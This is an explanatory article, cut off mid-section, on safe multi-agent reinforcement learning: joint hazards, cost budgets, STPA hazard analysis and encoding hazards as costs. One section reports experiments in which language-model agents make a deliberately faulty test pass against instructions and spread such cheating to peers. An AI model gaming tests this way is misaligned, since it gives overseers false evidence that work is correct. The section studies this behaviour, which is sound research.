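# Safe multi-agent reinforcement learning: defining hazardous joint outcomes and keeping learning agents away from them

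## Several learning agents and one shared outcome

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several decision-making programs, or agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Researchers have applied it to warehouse robots, self-driving cars, electronic markets and video games. Safe multi-agent reinforcement learning also requires the agents to avoid harmful outcomes while they pursue their task. The harm, such as an injury or a destroyed robot, is called a *loss*. A *hazard* is a state or condition of the whole system that leads to a loss under some worst-case circumstances.

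Unlike a single agent, several agents can create a *joint hazard*, which depends on what two or more of them do and can't be identified from any one agent's behaviour. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in a footnote, in which two cars, each unaware of the other, both decide to cross an unprotected junction, although either decision would have been fine alone.

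Methods for preventing this all work from a *specification*, a formal statement of which states, actions or histories the designers forbid. Any guarantee a method offers covers only the hazards in that statement, so much of its value depends on how well the designers can specify them.

### One agent

In the single-agent case, the agent receives the *state* of its environment at each time step, picks an *action*, and gets back a number, the *reward*. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. The agent's *policy* is its rule for picking: it gives the probability π(a | s) of taking action a in state s. One complete run is an episode. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in a run, usually with later rewards scaled down by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

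G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Learning means adjusting the policy to maximize the expected return. This model is called a Markov decision process; "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) illustrates the model with a Mars rover that has to bring samples back to base. A steep slope gets it there in one move for a reward of +10, but half the time the rover falls off a cliff, for −10, so the slope averages 0. A longer route loses a point at each of two stops and carries a chance of about 0.3 of getting stuck, for −3, but it still averages a little under +5, so the rover learns to take it. The rover avoids the slope only because of the −10. If the designers had put 0 there, the slope would average +5 and narrowly beat the longer route.

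The rover does not have these numbers in advance, so it has to *explore*, which means trying actions whose results it does not yet know. A common method is to take a random action with some small probability ε and otherwise take the action that currently looks best. A rover that learns this way discovers the cliff by driving over it, which is acceptable in a simulator but could destroy the rover on Mars.

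### Several agents

A Markov game keeps the states and replaces the single action with a *joint action* a = (a¹, …, aⁿ), the combination of actions that all n agents take at one time step. The next state and the rewards depend on the joint action. The agents' rewards may conflict, but the difficulty already appears in the cooperative case that Gu and colleagues consider, where all agents have the same reward function.

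Each agent has its own policy, and the joint policy is their product:

π(a | s) = π¹(a¹ | s) × … × πⁿ(aⁿ | s)

The multiplication is valid only if the agents' choices are statistically independent given the state. Often an agent does not observe the full state, so its policy uses its own partial observations instead.

One central policy could choose the joint action, but it would need everyone's observations and a reliable link to every agent. Albrecht and colleagues note that, for cars, it may not be realistic to send and receive the camera and sensor data of all surrounding vehicles in real time. The usual compromise is *centralised training with decentralised execution*, in which agents may share information while learning, typically in simulation, but afterwards each acts on its own observations.

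The same textbook gives an example of how acting independently can lead to worse outcomes. Two vehicles are on a collision course, and each can stay on course or leave it. If one stays and the other leaves, the one that stays earns 7 and the other earns 2. If both leave, each earns 6, and if both stay, each earns 0. If both randomise independently, there is one arrangement in which neither can gain by changing its policy alone (a *Nash equilibrium*). Each vehicle then stays with probability 1/3, so both stay in one play out of nine, and each averages about 4.7. Suppose instead that a common signal selects one of the other three combinations with equal probability, and each vehicle sees only its own part. They never both stay, each averages 5, and neither gains by departing from the signal. The improvement comes from correlating their actions, which separate policies cannot do unless the agents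 observe something in common.

### Adding costs and budgets

A *constrained Markov game* adds two things to the model. A *cost* is a number, separate from reward, that measures how far a step or an episode violates the specification. A *budget* is the highest cost that a constraint allows. In full, the game consists of:

- a set of agents, 1 to n;
- a set of states, with a probability distribution over starting states;
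- a set of actions for each agent, which together make up the joint actions;
- transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) from a state and a joint action to the next state;
- a reward function R(s, a), here common to all the agents;
- cost functions C₁(s, a), …, Cₘ(s, a), with budgets d₁, …, dₘ;
- a discount factor γ.

The agents look for the joint policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

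subject to

Jₖ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Cₖ(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ dₖ for every k from 1 to m,

where E is the expected value when the agents follow π. A policy that meets every constraint is *feasible*. Note that these inequalities limit an average, so a feasible policy can still violate the specification in some episodes. With a single agent, the model reduces to the constrained Markov decision process, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace to Eitan Altman's work of 1999.

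Papers differ on what a cost may depend on. *SafeDiSTL* (2026), a method for breaking joint constraints into parts, uses a single cost that depends on the state and the joint action, with one budget per episode. Gu and colleagues give each agent its own costs and budgets, and an agent's costs depend only on the state and that agent's action. They argue that this is realistic because an action's immediate effect is local and others suffer later. For example, when a car runs a red light, it disturbs the traffic, which becomes dangerous soon afterwards.

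That is a fair description of red lights, but it fits their junction footnote less well, because a cost on one car's action is the same whether the other car waits or also goes. The cost can reflect the collision only a step later, once the state contains two damaged cars. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2023) draw a similar distinction between safety properties in *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems*. One robot's position is enough to check that it has kept clear of an obstacle, while checking that robots have kept clear of each other requires all their positions. When the hazard is the combination of actions, a cost on the joint action is more direct.

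### Two cars at a junction

Suppose two cars reach an unmarked junction at the same moment. Each chooses *wait* or *go*, and only (go, go) is hazardous. In this simplified example, every (go, go) is a collision, each encounter is a one-step episode, and the pair receives a reward of 1 for each car that goes.

| Car A | Car B | Reward | Cost | Probability if each car goes with probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
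| wait | wait | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| go | wait | 1 | 0 | 0.09 |
| wait | go | 1 | 0 | 0.09 |
| go | go | 2 | 1 | 0.01 |

A probability of 0.1 can come from ordinary exploration. A car that has learned to wait, but still picks randomly between going and waiting one time in five, goes in 10% of encounters. If two such cars choose independently, both go in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of encounters. Over 100 encounters, the probability of at least one collision is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

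Inspecting each car's log separately would not reveal how often the two collide. Each log shows a car that goes in one encounter out of ten. The logs would look the same if the cars never went at the same time, or if they only went together and collided in 10% of encounters. The 1% figure comes from the cars acting independently, which is a property of the pair.

### Why a penalty may not be enough

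The obvious remedy is to take something off the reward when both cars go. Call the penalty P. Suppose the cars are identical, cannot communicate, and each go with probability q. On average 2q cars go per encounter, and both go with probability q², so the expected return is

2q − Pq².

The slope of this expression is 2 − 2Pq, which is zero at q = 1/P. When P is at least 1, this is the best value of q, and it gives a return of 1/P and a collision rate of 1/P². With a smaller penalty, both cars should always go.

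With P = 10, each car goes one time in ten. The collision rate is still 1%, and the return is 0.1. If one car went and the other waited, the return would be 1 and they would never collide. Raising the penalty reduces collisions only because the cars rarely go, and no finite penalty brings the rate to zero. At P = 100, they collide once in 10,000 encounters and the return is 0.01.

A collision budget does not fix this on its own. If the same two cars must maximise 2q while colliding in at most 1% of encounters, the best choice is again q = 0.1. The budget does let the designer state the tolerable collision rate directly instead of guessing the penalty that would produce it. Training methods can adjust that penalty automatically, using Lagrange multipliers. Even the right penalty may not single out a safe policy. In a two-agent example in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov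 Potential Games* (2023), three joint policies tie for best at the correct penalty, and one of them breaks the constraint.

The junction result depends on the cars having identical random policies. If they go with different probabilities, q₁ and q₂, the return becomes q₁ + q₂ − Pq₁q₂. For P = 10, the return is then highest when one car always goes and the other always waits. Small changes in opposite directions also help. Probabilities of 0.15 and 0.05 give a return of 0.125, compared with 0.1 when both cars use 0.1. But when both use 0.1, neither car can raise the return by changing its own probability alone, because going adds 1 − 10 × 0.1 = 0 on average, the same as waiting.

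This pattern also occurs outside junctions. In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) proved that when agents with a common payoff must all use the same policy, any locally optimal policy is also a Nash equilibrium. They also identified broad classes of games in which these optima, when randomised, are unstable if the agents change their policies together in different directions. A learner that considers only identical policies cannot make such a change.

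Agents also commonly use identical policies. In *parameter sharing*, all agents run the same neural network, which saves memory and lets every agent's experience train the one policy. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) describes it as the dominant approach in cooperative work. Parameter sharing can reduce performance, and the reduction can grow quickly with the size of the team. *Heterogeneous-Agent Mirror Learning* (2022) describes a game in which an even number n of agents receive a reward of 1 only if the first half choose one of two actions and the second half choose the other. Agents with separate policies can succeed every time. Agents that share one policy and randomise independently succeed with probability at most 2/2ⁿ, which is one half for two agents and 1 in 512 for ten.

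The simplest fix is to give the agents something that tells them apart, such as an index number in each agent's observation. Albrecht and colleagues warn that in practice one network may still fail to learn several distinct behaviours from an index. Real cars already differ because they approach from different directions, and a rule of the road can use that difference to set the order in which they go.

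However, all the agents have to follow the same rule. In a small game in *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025), two separately trained teams can each settle on a convention that earns 2, yet a pair with one member from each team gets −2. Similarly, at the junction, one fleet might learn that the northbound car goes first and another that the eastbound car does. Each fleet is safe on its own roads, but if the two share a junction, both cars go whenever a northbound car from the first fleet meets an eastbound car from the second.

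### Learning while the others learn

Learning adds another difficulty, because each agent's environment includes the other agents, whose behavior keeps changing as they learn. This is called *non-stationarity*. It also occurs with a single agent, whose estimates of future reward shift as its own policy changes, but in that case the rules of the environment stay the same.

At the junction, with P = 10, an extra "go" by car A is worth 1 − 10q₂ on average, where q₂ is the probability that car B goes. If B goes 1% of the time, that comes to 0.9, so A should go. The same calculation applies to B. If both cars switch to always going at the same time, they collide in every encounter and earn −8. At the next update, waiting looks better to both, so both wait, and the cycle starts over. Practical learning algorithms take smaller steps, so the swings are gentler, but each agent still learns from data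 about a partner that has since changed.

A measured collision rate therefore goes out of date. A's record against last week's version of B is weak evidence of how safely it will act with today's version. Many algorithms also store old experience and train on it repeatedly. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of a chess program that keeps playing a weak opening because its memory is full of games from before the opponent learned to counter it. They add that the known proofs of convergence apply only to restricted kinds of game.

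Then there is the number of combinations, which is the product of the sizes of the agents' action sets. In the textbook's running example, robots with six actions each collect items on a grid; three robots have 216 joint actions and five have 7,776. Twenty cars that can only wait or go have more than a million. The number of states grows in the same way when each agent brings its own position. (The growth comes from adding things to control. Dividing a power plant's 1,000 control variables among more agents leaves the number of joint actions as it was.)

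Joint hazards are hard to find by trial and error because agents' actions can combine in so many ways. If a hazard requires five agents to do something at the same moment, and each does it independently one time in ten, the hazard occurs about once in 100,000 steps. A test of a few thousand steps will probably miss it, but it will occur about ten times on average in a system that runs for a million steps.

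Letting each agent learn separately avoids the explosion in joint actions, and it can work well. When Albrecht and colleagues compared the two approaches with a pair of foraging robots, separate learners mastered the task faster than one central learner because each had 6 actions to explore in every state, compared with 36 for the central learner. But a separate learner keeps a single value for "go", averaged over whatever the other car happened to do, so it can't record that (go, wait) is fine and (go, go) is a crash. A learner that values joint actions can record this, but it has to learn a value for every combination.

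A designer therefore has several decisions to make, roughly in this order. The first is which joint outcomes count as hazards, including unsafe combinations such as (go, go). The designer then decides how to write them in a form that a learner can use and how strict the limit should be, since "never" and "rarely on average" lead to different systems. If the agents share a limit, the designer has to divide it among them or find another way to hold each to its part. The next step is to train the agents under the constraint. After that, the designer may add a shield, a component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions while the system runs, or a comparable correction for continuous controls such as steering. The last step is to test the trained team. All the later steps depend on the initial list of hazards, because if a hazard isn't on it, no limit covers that hazard and the agents can stay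 within every limit and still cause it.

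## Finding the joint outcomes that count as hazards

Many older methods in safety engineering, such as fault tree analysis, look for components that might fail. They are little help when two cars that are both working properly collide at a junction. Nancy Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) instead treats safety as a control problem. In this view, an accident happens because nothing kept the system within safe limits, which is possible even if every component works.

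Thomas's *Developing STPA Scenarios* (2025) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft's legs unfolded as planned during its descent. Sensors in the footpads picked up vibration that was within the design limits and sent the computer a brief signal, as required. The computer treated the signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines, as specified for touchdown. The lander fell to the surface, hitting it at about 80 km/h.

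### Losses, hazards and constraints

The analysis starts with losses. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a loss broadly as anything of value to the stakeholders that they are not willing to lose, such as a life, a vehicle, a mission, a reputation or a secret. To list the losses, the analyst identifies the stakeholders, asks what each one values and turns each answer into a loss.

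Take a warehouse in which two robots, A and B, carry shelves of goods through a crossing that has room for only one of them. People work nearby. A short list of losses might be:

- L-1: injury to a person
- L-2: damage to a robot or its load
- L-3: late orders

The next step is to identify the hazards, for which Leveson and Thomas give three criteria. A hazard must be a state or condition of the system as a whole, so bad weather does not qualify, and neither does "brake failure", which is a possible cause of a hazard. It must lead to a loss in some worst-case environment, but not necessarily in every environment. And it must be something to prevent. "Aircraft in flight" meets the first two criteria but not the third, because aircraft are meant to fly.

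They illustrate the difference between a hazard and a loss with a nuclear power plant. Whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone depends on the wind and on how close the nearest city is. The engineers control neither, but they do control the release, so the release is the hazard. For the warehouse, two hazards will do for now:

- H-1: two robots are in the crossing at the same time [L-1, L-2, L-3]
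- H-2: a robot waits at the crossing for more than two minutes [L-3]

The brackets link each hazard to the losses it can cause. Most double entries might end with a scraped shelf or no damage, but one could injure someone if a person is standing beside the crossing and the load is top-heavy. If one double entry in fifty leads to a loss, agents that learn from hazards get fifty times as many warnings as agents that learn only from losses, and get them before anyone is hurt.

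A *safety constraint* usually forbids a hazard, for example by requiring that at most one robot be in the crossing at a time. A constraint can also require a response if the hazard occurs anyway, for instance that the system detect a second robot in the crossing and stop both before they touch. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming a solution this early, because a constraint such as "install a traffic light" would rule out better ideas before anyone has considered them.

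### Who controls what

The analyst then draws the *control structure*, a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. In the warehouse, a supervisor sets the rules for the fleet software, the software assigns routes to the robots, and each robot drives its own motors. Every controller has a *process model*, a representation of whatever it controls, and the one in the lander's computer was wrong.

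Leveson and Thomas note that the diagram alone sometimes exposes a flaw, such as two controllers that can send conflicting commands to the same component with no way to resolve the conflict. They also warn that an arrow means only that a controller can send a command. The rest of the analysis examines whether anyone receives or follows it.

Once the diagram is done, the analyst checks each command for *unsafe control actions*, which lead to a hazard in a particular context. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) lists the standard four types. A controller can fail to give a needed command, or give one that causes a hazard. It can also give a suitable command too early, too late or in the wrong order, or continue it for too long or stop it too soon. For robot A, "enter the crossing while B is in it" and "stop halfway across" are both unsafe control actions.

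The last step is to write *loss scenarios*, which explain how this could come about. Some explain why a controller would choose the unsafe action. For example, a tall shelf may block A's camera, or A may have an old message about B's position. Others explain how a safe command could fail to take effect, such as when a command to wait from the fleet software never reaches A. Each scenario suggests a further requirement or a test.

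### When the controller is a neural network

A learned policy is hard to represent in a control structure. A conventional drone has separate modules for perception, path planning and motor control, so an analyst can examine each module's commands in turn. A neural network trained end to end maps sensor readings directly to motor commands, and no identifiable part of it issues an "avoid the obstacle" command. The analyst also can't feasibly check every combination of state and action when both are continuous.

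*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by dividing the mission instead of the controller. The agent still trains on the entire task, because part of reinforcement learning's appeal is that it finds strategies that balance all the objectives at once. Analysts then test the trained agent one phase at a time. They can identify the phases from the order of events, from expert knowledge, or by grouping states in which the network shows similar patterns of activation. In each phase, they look for unsafe actions, then disturb the conditions to see when the policy breaks down. They use the results to set limits for safe operation and change the training, then repeat the process.

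The test case is a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. It must stay under 15 m/s, keep at least 0.25 m from obstacles and drop its package within 0.5 m of the target. The losses are death or injury, property damage, damage to the drone and mission failure. The three hazards are getting closer than the minimum separation to an obstacle or another aircraft, failing to reach the destination, and failing to recover from an excessive manoeuvre.

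The mission has three phases: takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. The paper reports results for obstacle avoidance. In that phase, the four types of unsafe action are failing to avoid an obstacle, swerving when nothing is there, swerving too late, and swerving with too little force. After 20 million training steps, the drone had to get past one tree or a cluster of three trees to reach a target on the other side.

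| Obstacle | Wind | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One tree | none | 100% |
| One tree | 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| One tree | 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| One tree | 9 m/s | 55% |
| One tree | 18 m/s | 40% |
| Three trees | none | 90% |

Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute most of the failures to avoidance that was usually too weak but sometimes, in wind, too strong. They conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to those it was trained in, with obstacles of constant size and wind up to 4.5 m/s.

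That conclusion seems inconsistent with their own list of hazards. In the easiest test, with one tree and no wind, all 20 flights counted as successes even though the drone broke the 0.25 m limit, which is the first hazard on the list. Twenty flights is also a small sample. A drone that failed one flight in ten would still complete 20 in a row about 12% of the time. To correct the weaknesses, the researchers added 3 million training steps at each wind level and a penalty for flying too close, but they left the results of the retraining for a later paper. The case therefore shows that the method finds problems, but not how well it fixes them.

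It also involves only one agent. The first hazard includes other aircraft, but the obstacles in the reported tests are trees, which don't move. A second drone would react, perhaps by swerving to the same side. One drone may also be landing while another takes off, so three phases give nine combinations for two drones and 243 for five. Unlike wind, a partner that is still learning also adapts to the drone's policy.

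Of the 31 papers on STPA and learning systems that Qi and colleagues surveyed, only four dealt with groups of mobile robots. Only two modelled the system's development as well as its operation, although the root cause of a learned mistake may lie in the data or the training. In a team, training includes the partners each agent practised with, so a robot whose partners always gave way may never have learned to check crossings.

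### Unsafe combinations

Kopeikin's *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (2024), a doctoral thesis that Leveson supervised, extends STPA to teams of controllers. The extended method, STPA-Teaming, examines combinations of control actions by several controllers and looks for four problems in how they share authority: gaps, where nobody is in charge of something; overlaps, where more than one controller is; transfers of authority at the wrong moment; and mismatches. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, explain a mismatch as one agent having the authority to act while a different agent is responsible for the outcome.

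At the warehouse crossing, the analysis might look like this:

| Robot A | Robot B | Situation | Outcome | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| enters | enters | Each believes it has right of way | H-1 | Overlap |
| waits | waits | Each has orders to let the other go first | H-2 after two minutes | Gap |
| enters | is leaving | The software gives A the right of way once B's front wheels are out, but B's load is still in the crossing | H-1 | Transfer |
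| enters | is crossing slowly | B has the job of preventing collisions, but A may enter whenever it likes | H-1 | Mismatch |
| enters | waits | A single encounter | Safe | None |
| enters every time | waits every time | A shuttles back and forth, and nobody has the job of giving B a turn | H-2 | Gap |

Ordinary STPA can express most of this, because the context of robot A's action can include what robot B is doing, but the analyst has to think of including that. Waiting looks like the safe choice for either robot, so an analyst who studies one robot at a time could easily miss the second row. The last two rows contain the same joint action and differ only in their history. A list of forbidden joint actions can't distinguish them, so the designer will need a notation that covers sequences.

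The number of combinations becomes a problem as robots are added. With four types of unsafe action per robot, two robots have 16 combinations and ten have more than a million. Kopeikin uses an algorithm that works at a more abstract level and partly automates the search. To see how abstraction helps, suppose that ten robots are interchangeable and each either enters or waits. They have 1,024 joint actions, but only three cases matter for the crossing: nobody enters, one robot enters, or more than one does. This reduction depends on the robots being alike. If one of them carries a load that sticks out two metres, its cases must be listed separately.

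In a case study of crewed and uncrewed aircraft flying together, STPA-Teaming found causes of unsafe behaviour that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This is encouraging, though a second analysis of any system tends to find something new, whichever method the analyst uses. Bishop's *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System* (2024) applies the method to aircraft that must keep a laser link pointed at each other, and also finds scenarios in which poor coordination causes the link to drop.

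### Hazards that nobody listed

Some joint hazards come to light only when the agents run together. Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, define such emergent behaviour formally. Let F be a test that comes out true if a policy meets the specification. A property of the team is emergent if

F(π) ≠ F(π₁) ∧ … ∧ F(πₙ),

where π is the joint policy, π₁ to πₙ are the agents' own policies, and ∧ means "and". For safety, the worrying case is the one in which every agent passes and the team fails. Altmann and colleagues trace it to the way designers divide up a task. The designer has a goal for the whole system in mind, but has to give each agent its own reward and its own observations, and these local versions may not add up to the original goal.

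One example is a small grid with two rooms and one door. Each agent loses a point per step and earns 50 for reaching a target on the far side. The agents train separately and learn the shortest route. When they are then run together, they reach the door at the same moment and block each other until the run ends after 30 steps. In a second grid, where the agents collect coins, one agent can end up trailing the other without ever collecting any. Similar behavior occurred in 15 of 20 random arrangements of the coins.

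The remedies worked, but they were specific to the layout. Sending one learning agent on a short detour before the door brought the average down to 13 steps. Only six of the ten training runs for the learning agents converged. Agents that planned their route instead of learning it took 16.8 steps after a change to the step penalties at different points on the grid.

The blocked door resembles the second row of the warehouse table, and anyone who knew that both agents would use the door could have predicted it. Altmann and colleagues trained the agents separately because they had in mind products from different vendors that first meet in use. That case is harder because there may be nobody whose control structure includes both products.

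For systems like that, Hammond, Chan and colleagues provide a set of prompts in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). They sort failures by the agents' incentives. In *miscoordination*, the agents want the same thing but fail to achieve it together. In *conflict*, they want different things, as when two companies' robots compete for one crossing. In *collusion*, they cooperate at someone else's expense, as when pricing programs keep prices high. Seven risk factors can contribute to these failures:

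- information asymmetries, where some agents know things that others don't;
- network effects, where a small change spreads through the connections between agents;
- selection pressures, where training or competition favours harmful traits;
- destabilising dynamics, where agents' reactions to one another feed on themselves;
- problems of commitment and trust, where agents can't make promises that others have reason to believe;
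- emergent agency, where a group acquires goals or abilities that none of its members has;
- multi-agent security, which covers attacks that exploit the links between agents.

None of these is a hazard by Leveson and Thomas's criteria, because a term like "network effects" doesn't describe a state of a particular system. They are better used to raise questions about the control structure. In the warehouse, an analyst considering network effects would ask which other aisles fill up when one crossing is blocked.

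### Cheating that spreads between agents

Recent experiments show how far a group's behavior can depart from what tests of single agents suggest. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier language models. The agents did no reinforcement learning during the experiments because their weights were fixed, and they influenced one another only through what they could read.

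Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code tailored to them. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the fault. Cheating meant making the faulty test pass. In team conditions, the agents could open a shared record of their teammates' earlier submissions, which an automatic check had usually labelled "accepted" or "rejected".

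When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, compared with 33% in the first round of teamwork, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Single agents who read that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents who saw an empty record but not the sentence cheated in 4 of 68. Once an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

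Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, but the effect also appeared in the other OpenAI models Vaid tested. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. When the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. When they posted warnings about the faulty test, the share was 12% after the same three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The cheating did not carry over to the networks' second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, though, it did carry over.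 Among agents that had an accepted cheat in view on the first problem, 70% cheated on the next problem in the same conversation, even though its record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty.

An STPA analyst could have predicted part of this without running an experiment. The automatic check is a controller, and labelling a cheat "accepted" is an unsafe control action. The analyst would probably have listed "rejected" as the safe alternative, which was only partly true. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. Even a record of six honest teammates failing the faulty test raised cheating from 0% to 14%. It seems unlikely that anyone would have listed such a record as a hazard before seeing the data.

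Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the results don't establish how often cheating would start to spread in ordinary use. They still give a reason to distrust a safety record based only on agents working alone.

### Can a list be complete?

No list of hazards can be complete. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that RL-STPA can't guarantee to find every loss scenario, and that even systematic tests may miss rare cases. A guarantee that covers only the listed hazards can still be useful, because how much a gap in the list matters depends on where it is.

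Failing to foresee a cause may do no harm if the hazard itself is on the list. For example, if nobody foresaw that sunlight through a loading door would blind robot A's camera, "two robots in the crossing" would still be listed, and a safeguard that tracks the robots' positions by other means would still work. This is a good reason to describe hazards without their causes, as Leveson and Thomas recommend. They also suggest grouping hazards when there are more than about seven to ten, because it is harder to notice what is missing from a long list.

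A missing hazard is more serious. If robots have to wait for the crossing, they will queue, and the queue may block a fire exit. If nobody listed a blocked exit as a hazard, the agents have no reason to queue anywhere else, and the rule that prevents collisions has created a new danger. A missing loss is the worst omission, because every hazard and constraint traces back to a loss, and people are unlikely to look in a later step for one that nobody wrote down.

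Broader wording covers some hazards that narrower wording misses, but it can become too vague to act on. For example, "a person comes to harm" covers almost everything but doesn't help a robot decide when to brake.

Designers can roughly estimate how many hazards they have missed by having two teams search separately. If one team finds 12 hazards, the other finds 10, and 8 appear on both lists, the second team found two thirds of the first team's hazards. If its 10 hazards are also two thirds of all the hazards, the total is about 15. The teams have found 14 between them, so about one is missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The method assumes that the teams miss hazards independently of each other. Teams with the same training will tend to overlook the same hazards, which makes the estimate too low.

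The better answer to the objection is to alternate between analysis, testing and retraining, as RL-STPA does, because analysis and testing find different things. Random testing is unlikely to produce a hazard that requires five agents to act at once, but an analyst can spot it on paper and then stage it in a test. Testing, in turn, reveals effects like the spread of rejected cheats. After retraining, some of the earlier evidence is out of date, so the designers have to test the whole team again.

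The RL-STPA cycle stops when the agent meets all the safety criteria. Those criteria come from the list of hazards, so the cycle can end without addressing a hazard that isn't on the list. Some of the search therefore has to come from outside the cycle, through incident reports, reviewers who had no part in the design, or software that flags unfamiliar situations. Altmann and colleagues suggest using such anomaly detection so that a system can detect when it is sharing its environment with agents it never trained with.

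The choice of hazards also affects which system looks safest. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran twelve language models through four safety benchmarks that together covered three kinds of risk. Agreement between the benchmarks' rankings of the models was 0.10, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Four benchmarks are a small sample, but the result suggests that doing well against one list of hazards is weak evidence that a model would do well against another.

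### Whose losses count

Leveson and Thomas let stakeholders choose the losses, which management, regulators or customers may define. A loss can go on the list if any stakeholder finds it unacceptable, and the analysts should record any they deliberately leave out. The rule is broad, but it depends on who counts as a stakeholder. The Handbook's examples are users, producers, customers and operators, which may not include a pedestrian at a junction full of self-driving cars.

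Once a loss is on the list, the parties can still disagree about its rank. The delivery drone's list includes both death or injury and mission failure. In a strong wind, turning back protects people but means abandoning the delivery, so a designer who weighs the two losses equally has made a decision about other people's safety, perhaps without noticing. Leveson and Thomas allow losses to be ranked, but someone has to decide whose ranking to use.

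In other cases, one party's loss is another's gain. When pricing programs learn to keep prices high, buyers lose and sellers profit. If the sellers commission the system and write the list of hazards, high prices won't be on it, and the agents can collude without breaking any constraint. Air traffic control deals with a milder conflict of this kind. If every airline flew whenever and wherever it liked, Leveson and Thomas write, too many aircraft might try to land at the same airport at 5 pm. A controller keeps aircraft apart and maximises total traffic, which may mean a worse route for some flights. The airlines still have different interests, but the controller has the authority to decide between them.

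Where no such authority exists, designers can at least keep each party's loss as a separate constraint with its own limit, so that averaging doesn't hide anyone's loss. These limits may be incompatible. Suppose the warehouse workers want no robot in the crossing while a person is within five metres of it, and people are that close for 40 minutes of every hour. If each trip through the crossing takes 30 seconds, the remaining 20 minutes allow 40 trips. If the operator needs 60, no policy can satisfy both. Either the workers or the operator must give something up, or someone must build a second crossing.

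## Writing a hazard in a form a learner can use

Designers must turn a hazard described in words, such as "two robots are in the crossing at the same time", into something a learning algorithm can compute, usually a number at each time step. They can write it as a set of states, a cost function, or a logical formula about the order of events. They can also have software derive a cost function from the English sentence or from recordings of experts who avoid the hazard. These forms differ in what they can express, and a guarantee covers only the parts of the hazard that the chosen form captures.

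### Forbidden states

Call the floor area of the crossing K, and the robots' positions p_A and p_B. The hazard is then the set of states

F = { s : p_A is in K and p_B is in K }.

A team is safe if it never enters F. F must be defined over both robots' positions together, because each robot is allowed in the crossing when the other is not there. If each robot had its own forbidden set, the designers could prevent the hazard only by closing the crossing to one of them.

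A set doesn't show how close a state outside it is to the hazard, though. Suppose A has stopped in the crossing and B is 1 m from the edge, travelling towards it at 2 m/s, with brakes that slow it by 1 m/s every second. B needs 2 m to stop, so it will enter even if it brakes at once. That state is outside F, as is a state in which both robots are parked. Designers who know how the robots move can enlarge F to include states in which a robot can't stop in time. But a set of positions can't express the other warehouse hazard, a robot that waits for more than two minutes, unless the state also contains a timer.

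### Costs

The obvious cost is 1 at each step when the state is in F and 0 otherwise. Its total over an episode is the number of steps when both robots were in the crossing, so one long overlap can add more to the total than several short ones.

Costs can also carry weights. In the driving part of LaMaSafe, a benchmark from *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a collision has a cost of 5 and breaking a traffic rule has a cost of 1. A total of 5 can mean one crash or five lesser offences. Separate costs with separate budgets would distinguish these cases. Discounting also weights costs by when they occur, which designers may not intend. With γ = 0.99, a double entry at step 100 counts about 0.37 times as much as one at the start.

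Some designers skip the separate cost and subtract penalties from the reward. *SAT-MARL* (Ritz, Phan and colleagues, 2020) did this for a simulated factory in which agents carry items around a 5 × 5 grid of machines. Agents gained 1 for finishing a task and lost 0.1 at each time step. They also lost 0.1 for leaving the marked paths, 0.2 for using the wrong machine, 0.4 for a collision and 1 for ignoring an emergency signal. The combined penalty for two collisions was therefore smaller than the reward for one task. This did no harm in the simulation, where an agent that bumped into another stayed where it was. But a real robot that could save time by pushing past another might gain more reward by doing so.

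### One robot's action or both

The inputs of a cost function limit what it can charge for. The own-action costs that Gu and colleagues use have the form

Cⁱ(s, aⁱ),

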